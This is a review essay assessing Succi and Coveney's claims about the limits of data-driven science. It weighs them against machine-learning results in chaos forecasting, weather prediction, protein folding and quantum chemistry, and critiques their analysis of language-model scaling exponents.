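Sanjuán (2020) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* how Pathak and colleagues trained a network on a record of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos in space and time. Without access to the equation, the network predicted the system for about eight Lyapunov times, as reported in *Model-free prediction of large spatiotemporally chaotic systems from data* (2018). When the group combined machine learning with a physical model, the forecast lasted twelve. By the formula above, adding the physical model helped about as much as a 55-fold reduction in the initial error. The published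 version of Succi and Coveney's essay cites Pathak's paper and lists chaotic systems among the fields where machine learning assists simulation, though the preprint's list omits them.

Later models can forecast a chaotic system without being trained on it. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested Chronos, a general forecasting model whose training data contained no such systems, on 135 of them. It was given 512 points from each, about 17 Lyapunov times. Its three largest versions stayed accurate for longer than all but one of the models trained on the system being forecast. In one example it tracked the Lorenz equations, a classic chaotic system, for more than three Lyapunov times, though it could do much worse from a different starting point. Even after its forecasts became inaccurate, they kept the right overall shape and statistics. Zhang and Gilpin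 attribute much of this to "context parroting", which is close to forecasting without a theory because the model copies what followed a similar stretch earlier in the record.

Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) instead trained a model, *Panda*, on 20,000 artificial chaotic systems, and it could then forecast unfamiliar ones, including some from laboratory experiments. Panda relies on theory in a looser sense, because they generated its training data by solving equations, but not the equations of the system it has to predict.

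### Weather forecasts

Learned models are now used in routine weather forecasting, which was Coveney's favourite example of something physical equations can do and data mining can't. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a learned model called AIFS alongside its physical model, and reported that AIFS was up to 20% more accurate on many measures. The US weather service introduced its own learned models that December.

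Coveney and Highfield call claims that AI outperforms conventional forecasts "contentious", and argue that it cannot simulate the butterfly effect. They cite *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023), in which Selz and Craig gave a model called Pangu-Weather two almost identical starting states. In a physical model the tiny difference grows very fast at first, but in Pangu-Weather it didn't, so a researcher relying on it would wrongly conclude that weather is predictable without limit. When the initial differences were as large as today's measurement errors, Pangu-Weather behaved much like the physical models, so the defect matters more for studying predictability than for forecasting tomorrow's weather.

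Unprecedented weather is a more serious problem. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues removed all cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from a model's training data. The model forecast ordinary weather as well as before but could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues report a similar result for models with unaltered training data. The European centre's physical model beat several leading learned models on record heat, cold and wind, and the learned models tended to underestimate how far records would be broken. Both results support the 2016 paper's warning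 about going beyond the range of the data.

The success of these models on ordinary days depends partly on physical theory. Most of them train on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model to fill the gaps. AIFS also starts each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physical model helps to produce. GraphDOP, an experimental model that the European centre described in 2024, learns from observations alone and makes skilful forecasts up to about five days ahead, but the most accurate systems still depend on a physical model.

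### Many variables

Succi and Coveney use "hyper-dimensions" for what is usually called the curse of dimensionality, the term Coveney and colleagues used in 2016. Sampling a function at every combination of ten values per variable takes 1,000 measurements for three variables, 10 billion for ten variables, and 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 variables, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

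The same arithmetic limits forecasting by parroting. The chaotic systems in Zhang and Gilpin's test have only three to six variables, so they soon return close to an earlier state. But the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated in *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?* (1994) that finding a good match for the weather over a whole hemisphere would take about 10³⁰ years of records.

Learning is possible because real data rarely fill the space available to them. A photograph may contain 150,000 numbers, but almost all settings of those numbers look like static. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe where its data lie. *The intrinsic dimension of images and its impact on learning* (Pope et al., 2021) estimates it at between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Networks can benefit from such low dimensions.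 *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) covers functions that reduce many inputs to a few features and then jump between values according to those features. The paper shows that the number of weights needed for a given accuracy depends on the number of features rather than the number of inputs.

Low intrinsic dimension isn't enough on its own, since a grid with ten points along each of 26 dimensions would still need 10²⁶ examples. The function must also be regular enough for a network to interpolate between examples. Theory can also reduce dimension. Statistical mechanics describes a gas of 10²³ particles with a few quantities such as temperature and pressure, and Succi and Coveney acknowledge how much physicists have learned that way.

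Non-locality, the remaining barrier Succi and Coveney raise, is less of an obstacle than they suggest. Gravity simulations already avoid computing the force between every pair of stars by treating distant groups as single masses. In quantum physics, Carleo and Troyer's *Solving the quantum many-body problem with artificial neural networks* (2017) had shown that a neural network could represent the entangled states of some simple magnets.

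### Protein structure

Succi and Coveney called protein folding a problem that "remains very hard". A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a chain of 300 has about 600 angles that can vary. If each angle could take only three values, the chain would have about 10²⁸⁶ possible shapes.

In late 2020, less than two years after the essay appeared, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the final shapes of most proteins in a blind test nearly as accurately as experiments. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, and from comparisons of related proteins in different species. It does not simulate the forces that fold the protein chain. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so correlated mutations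 in distant parts of the sequence suggest that those parts are close together in space. Biologists knew why such correlations should exist, and DeepMind built some geometry into the network, but most of the predictive power came from data.

This was a breakthrough of the kind the essay had found little evidence for. Coveney and Highfield accept it as genuine but point to its limits. Terwilliger and colleagues found in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2024) that even confident predictions sometimes disagree with experimental measurements. Masters and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025) tested newer models, including AlphaFold 3, that predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. When they altered the protein so that the molecule should no longer bind, the models often still put it in the same place. AlphaFold also predicts a protein's final shape but not how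 it folds, so part of the original problem is still open.

### The electrons in molecules

Succi and Coveney's firmest prediction was that there is "absolutely no chance" of applying machine learning to the electronic structure of molecules. The computation needed for the most accurate calculations grows factorially with the size of the molecule, so they are feasible only for the smallest molecules. Succi and Coveney argued that each problem is in a class of its own, and that there would not be enough solved examples to learn from.

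One answer is to learn without any examples. In quantum mechanics, the energy computed from any trial wavefunction ψ, the mathematical description of the electrons, can never be lower than the true lowest energy *E*₀:

⟨ψ|*H*|ψ⟩ / ⟨ψ|ψ⟩ ≥ *E*₀

Here *H* is the operator for the molecule's total energy. Physicists can write this operator down exactly from the charges and masses of the molecule's particles, so a network can represent ψ and use the energy as its loss function. Pfau and colleagues did this in *Ab initio solution of the many-electron Schrödinger equation with deep neural networks* (2020) and matched or beat established high-accuracy methods on several small molecules. Their success depends completely on theory, since the equation takes the place of the data. The original method also requires a separate training run for each molecule, which takes a lot of computation. This fits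 Succi and Coveney's remark that every problem is in a class of its own.

Another approach improves density functional theory, the less computationally demanding method that most chemists use. It works with the density of electrons in space instead of the full wavefunction, and it would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one term in the energy. In *Pushing the frontiers of density functionals by solving the fractional electron problem* (2021), Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to supply that term. Some of their training examples were imaginary systems with a fraction of an electron, for which the correct behavior of the energy is known from theory.

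The shortage of examples has also eased. The dataset OMol25, which Meta and its academic partners released in 2025, contains more than 100 million density functional calculations covering 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms. Producing it took about six billion hours of processor time. Networks trained on it predict energies and forces in a tiny fraction of the time the original calculations took, without modelling the electrons. But the examples were all calculated from quantum theory, and they are only as accurate as density functional theory. Solved examples are still scarce for large molecules at the highest accuracy, the case Succi and Coveney had in mind.

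## How the argument was received and extended to language models

Two scientists cited the essay within about a year as an answer to Anderson, and neither checked its mathematics. Eberhard Voit, a biomedical engineer at Georgia Tech, gives the fuller summary in *Perspective* (2019). He reports Succi and Coveney's view that complex systems violate the statistical assumptions behind big data, such as the independence of events. But he adds that no one can deny the success of large-scale biological measurement combined with machine learning. If many studies of gene activity link the same genes to the same kind of phenomenon, he argues, there is probably some truth in the link even though nobody can prove it mathematically.

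Voit's view is closer to the essay's than this suggests. He treats data mining as a source of hypotheses for experimenters to test, which is also the main role Succi and Coveney give it. He also values mathematical models, and describes a case from his own laboratory in which data on malaria parasites implied biologically impossible growth rates. More blood samples of the same kind would have implied the same rates. His group guessed that many infected red blood cells were missing from the circulation, and a model confirmed that this could explain the data.

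Sanjuán mentions the essay in one sentence, as a defence of a hybrid method, and thanks Coveney for supplying references. He writes mainly about the difference between prediction and understanding. Ptolemy could predict where the planets would appear without knowing about gravity. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law to work out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unseen planet had to be, and astronomers then found Neptune. The same reasoning led them to expect another planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and only Einstein's theory explained Mercury's motion. A theory can therefore predict things that aren't in the data, but those predictions can be wrong.

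Coveney and Highfield repeated the essay's four replies in 2021 as settled points, which adds no independent support. *Big Data and the Little Big Bang* argues that theory-driven and data-driven science are not in a contest, because research has always combined the two. That counts against Anderson more than against Succi and Coveney, who also want to combine them. The critics Succi and Coveney have answered in print objected to their later work on language models.

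### From a "new scientific deal" to "Big AI"

Succi and Coveney end the essay by proposing "a new scientific deal", in which machine learning finds patterns and assists simulations while theory explains the results. They accept astronomy as a partial exception to their doubts, since sky surveys collect enormous amounts of data that machine learning has helped to interpret. They say little about how to combine the two methods in practice.

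Coveney and Highfield gave more detail in January 2026, in an article that Succi edited for the journal. They use the name "Big AI" for physics-informed machine learning, which constrains a network with known physical laws or combines it with a physical model. For example, suppose a network has to estimate the temperature *T* of a cooling cup of coffee at any time *t* from a few measurements *T*ᵢ. Ordinary training penalises only the mismatch with the measurements. A physics-informed version also penalises any violation of the law of cooling:

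loss = Σ (*T*(*t*ᵢ) − *T*ᵢ)² + *w* Σ (d*T*/d*t* + *k*(*T* − *T*room))²

Here *k* is the rate of cooling and *w* sets how much the law counts. Researchers can evaluate the second sum at any time, including times without measurements, so the law fills the gaps in the data.

Coveney and Highfield would go further and build conservation laws and symmetries into the network. They also want its parameters to have a physical meaning and every prediction to have reliable error bounds. To show why prediction alone isn't enough, they describe an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a model on planetary orbits. When the researchers adapted it to new physics tasks, it failed to apply Newton's mechanics and relied on shortcuts specific to each task.

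Big AI works only where scientists know the governing equations. Coveney and Highfield concede that it may struggle in economics and social systems. It therefore has least to offer in finance and the distribution of wealth, which were among the essay's main examples of where data mining goes wrong. Coveney and Highfield also say that it scales less well than pure machine learning, and they list benchmarking the two across many fields as work for the next one to three years. Until those benchmarks exist, the case that Big AI is generally better rests on individual successes, such as reconstructing the speed and pressure of a fluid from images of its flow.

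### The wall

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi apply their argument to language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They say they anticipated the problem in 2019, though less quantitatively and without data. The 2019 essay did predict that errors would shrink slowly in complex systems, but any small exponent for that decline would fit the prediction, whatever its cause.

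Their figures come from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who found in 2020 that a model's loss falls as a power of the resources that go into it:

*L* = (*N*c/*N*)^α

*N* can stand for the amount of data, the number of parameters or the amount of computation, and *N*c is a constant. The scaling exponent α was 0.095 for data, 0.075 for parameters and 0.05 for computation. Cutting the loss by a factor of 10 takes 10^(1/α) times the resources. Coveney and Succi round the exponent up to 0.1, which they consider generous, and get a factor of ten billion. The exponent for computation gives a factor of 10²⁰. Scientists already consider Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, slow, but it needs only 100 times the resources for the same tenfold improvement. Coveney and Succi conclude that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any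 reasonable measure".

Coveney and Succi attribute the small exponents to how networks transform their inputs. A linear function of a Gaussian quantity is still Gaussian, but a network that computed only linear functions could learn very little. Its layers therefore apply nonlinear functions, and the outputs are no longer Gaussian. Coveney and Succi argue that these outputs often have fat tails, which make uncertainty shrink slowly, and that Calude and Longo's spurious correlations worsen the problem.

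Coveney and Succi's step from non-Gaussian to fat-tailed fails in their own example. They pass a Gaussian input through the hyperbolic tangent, whose output always lies between −1 and 1 and so can't have fat tails. They acknowledge that a non-Gaussian distribution need not have fat tails. A network of the usual units, which output either their input or zero, also can't produce fat tails from Gaussian inputs, however many layers it has, because with fixed weights its output grows at most in proportion to its input. Coveney and Succi also never derive the value 0.1 from their explanation.

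*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) instead traces the exponent for data to two measurable properties of language. One is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the preceding text gets longer. This property doesn't depend on the network's design, so the explanation doesn't rely on fat-tailed outputs.

### Whether loss measures error

The error of a simulation is its distance from the right answer. A language model's loss, by contrast, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Someone who gives heads a probability of 50% on every toss of a fair coin has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. No amount of data can reduce this loss, because the forecast is already perfect.

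Coveney and Succi raised a version of this objection themselves. They wrote in 2025 that loss is only a "pseudo-metric", that slightly wrong predictions of the next word are often harmless, and that models have occasionally improved while their loss rose. They expected the difference between loss and error to disappear if language models had to do quantitative scientific work.

When critics pressed the point, Succi, Coveney and Hansen replied in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) that a sound numerical method must be consistent, meaning that its error vanishes as its resources become infinite. They think a field that gives up this requirement leaves much to be desired as a systematic science. But a learner that converges on 50% for a fair coin is consistent in the sense that matters, because it finds the true probability, even though its loss stays at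 0.69.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, interprets the part of the loss that never disappears as uncertainty about the output that remains once the prompt is known. For example, many programs with different variable names can meet the same specification, so a model can't predict the exact text, but any of them may work. Majumdar argues that models could in principle become completely reliable on formal proofs and fully specified code, but not on creative writing, because readers disagree about what is good. Benchmark scores fit this pattern, since the top scores are nearly perfect on mathematics benchmarks where the leading models score similarly, but well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks.

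In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty, using trivia questions, school mathematics and programming tasks. Larger models had lower estimated uncertainty, but this doesn't establish that they were more accurate, because a model can give a wrong answer with low uncertainty.

### The floor under the loss

If part of the loss can never disappear, a formula that lets it fall to zero will give the wrong exponent. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers call their formula the Chinchilla law, after the model the group trained:

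*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*N* is now the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The exponents are close to 1/3 rather than 0.1, so a tenfold cut takes about 1,000 times the resources instead of ten billion times. According to Succi and colleagues, Liu, Liu and Gore used this law to argue that the earlier exponents were too low because they were estimated without accounting for the floor.

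Succi and colleagues answer that the floor makes the problem worse. A constant has an exponent of zero, so the effective exponent of the total loss lies between zero and 1/3 and falls towards zero as the dataset grows. They calculate that even a small floor dominates the loss long before a dataset reaches the size used for modern models.

The Chinchilla law confirms this arithmetic. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the law gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Ten times the data would cut the data term, 0.163, by 48%, to 0.086, but lower the total by only 4%, to 1.86. The effective exponent for data at this point is about 0.024, even lower than the range Coveney and Succi started from.

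But more resources can reduce only 0.25 of the total loss. The rest is the floor of 1.69, which even a perfect predictor could not go below. A tenfold cut in the total, to 0.19, is therefore impossible, and the factor of ten billion does not correspond to any improvement a developer could achieve. If developers increase parameters and data together in the best proportion, the reducible part falls in inverse proportion to the 0.15 power of computation. Halving it takes about 90 times the computation, and a tenfold cut takes about three million times. These increases are still enormous and support Coveney and Succi's concern about energy, but they are far smaller than the factors of a million and 10²⁰ that an exponent of 0.05 implies. These estimates also depend on the floor, which Hoffmann and colleagues inferred from the shape of the curve and could not measure directly.

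*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) supports distinguishing the total loss from its parts. The paper splits the loss of 32 models, spanning five orders of magnitude in size, into three components. Two of them hardly change with model size, and only the third follows a reliable power law. This third component makes up a smaller share of the loss in larger models, so the total falls more slowly than expected even though the component keeps shrinking.

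### The 4/*d* rule

Succi and colleagues take a second argument for small exponents from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. If the data fill a *d*-dimensional unit cube, where *d* is the intrinsic dimension, dividing it into *N* equal cubes gives each one a side of *s* = *N*^(−1/*d*). If a model approximates a smooth function by a linear function within each small cube, its error is proportional to *s*². The loss is the square of the error, so it is proportional to *s*⁴ and falls as *N*^(−4/*d*).

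With 40 dimensions the exponent is 0.1. Succi and colleagues put the intrinsic dimension of language models' data at about 100, which gives an exponent of 0.04. The exponent is smaller for rough functions. In the simplest theory of turbulence, for example, the velocity difference between two points grows only as the cube root of their distance, which would divide the exponent by three.

Succi and colleagues introduce 4/*d* as a lower bound on the exponent, then conclude that any dataset with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1. A lower bound can't show that. For 100 dimensions the bound is 0.04, which an exponent of 1/3 also satisfies. The derivation also concerns an error that shrinks to zero, so it applies only to the loss above the irreducible floor. If the rule were exact, Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 for parameters would imply only about 12 dimensions. The floor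 and the 4/*d* rule are therefore competing explanations for the small exponent of the total loss, and if the floor accounts for it, a high dimension isn't needed.

In the same discussion, Succi and colleagues concede that language models do far better than a method that spreads its effort evenly over a grid. A grid method has an exponent of *a*/*D*, where *a* is the method's order of accuracy, typically 2, and *D* is the full number of dimensions. Coveney and Succi had calculated in 2025 that for a text of 100 ten-letter words, which they treat as 1,000 dimensions, such a method would need an order of 100 to reach an exponent of even 0.1. Language models do better because they concentrate on the small region where real text lies. Succi and colleagues call this "quite remarkable" and credit the models with partly taming the curse of dimensionality. In 2019 Succi and Coveney had only hoped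 that machine learning might help with it.

### Penrose and formal proof

Coveney and Succi limited their 2025 paper to models that predict text, although developers were already training models to reason in steps and use tools. They thought it unlikely that agents built from language models would escape the poor scaling, but suggested a more productive arrangement in which the model proposes ideas freely and other components evaluate them. Their example is AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes variants of a program and an evolutionary algorithm selects which ones to keep and refine. A dependable evaluator can make the results more reliable without lowering the model's loss. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being right, and a checker rejects every wrong one, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of a correct proof. Medicine has no such checker, because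 finding out whether a drug works takes a trial.

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In 2020 Sanjuán captioned a picture of a robot attempting mathematics, "We are very far from that." By 2026 the best models had nearly perfect scores on some of the mathematics benchmarks that Majumdar compared.

In a brief aside on artificial intelligence, Succi and Coveney wrote that the physicist Roger Penrose "argues cogently" that no digital computer will ever match the human brain on problems such as the "Gödelian undecidable", however many texts it takes in. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with mechanical rules and enough arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. He showed how to construct a statement *G* that amounts to "this system cannot prove *G*". If the system is consistent, it can't prove *G*,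 so *G* is true. Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that *G* is true, even though a computer bound by the system's rules can't prove it, and that human understanding must therefore involve something no computer can do.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam answered an earlier version of this argument in 1960. The mathematician knows only that *G* is true *if* the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that conditional statement too. Nobody knows whether a system complicated enough to represent a human mathematician's reasoning is consistent.

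Computer proofs in Lean can't settle this dispute. Lean is itself a formal system, so a theorem proved in Lean isn't one of the statements that Lean leaves undecided. Penrose's argument also sets no limit on which provable theorems a computer can find. A program that listed every possible proof would eventually reach all of them, though it would take impossibly long for a hard theorem. His argument is therefore a weak reason to expect little of AI, which is how Succi and Coveney used it. Mathematicians can in principle write nearly all their proofs in a system like Lean, so a computer limited to such proofs could still match them in almost all of their work.

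Pairing a language model with a proof checker doesn't support Anderson's claim that correlation is enough. The model learns from data, but its proofs can be trusted because the checker verifies the logic of each step. This combines learning with theory, although the theory is formal logic rather than the physics that Coveney and Highfield have in mind.

### What understanding is still for

At the start of their essay, Succi and Coveney ask whether understanding is overrated. One practical reason to value it is that scientists can use it to improve a poor prediction. Each parameter of a physical model stands for something, such as a rate of cooling, so if most of the uncertainty comes from one of them, researchers know what to measure more accurately. Coveney and Highfield point out that a network's weights have no such meaning. Even when researchers can find the weights responsible for most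 of the uncertainty, they don't know what to change, so they usually add more data. According to the Chinchilla law, this does improve predictions, but each further improvement of the same size takes more data than the last.

Coveney and Highfield make a stronger claim about medicine in their 2021 paper. They write that regulators are unlikely ever to accept machine learning alone as a basis for giving drugs to patients, because it is essential to explain when a drug works and when it fails. This overstates what regulators require. The US regulator approved lithium for mania in 1970 because there was evidence that it worked, although nobody knew how. Knowing the mechanism is more useful before the trials, when researchers have many candidate drugs and can test only a few.
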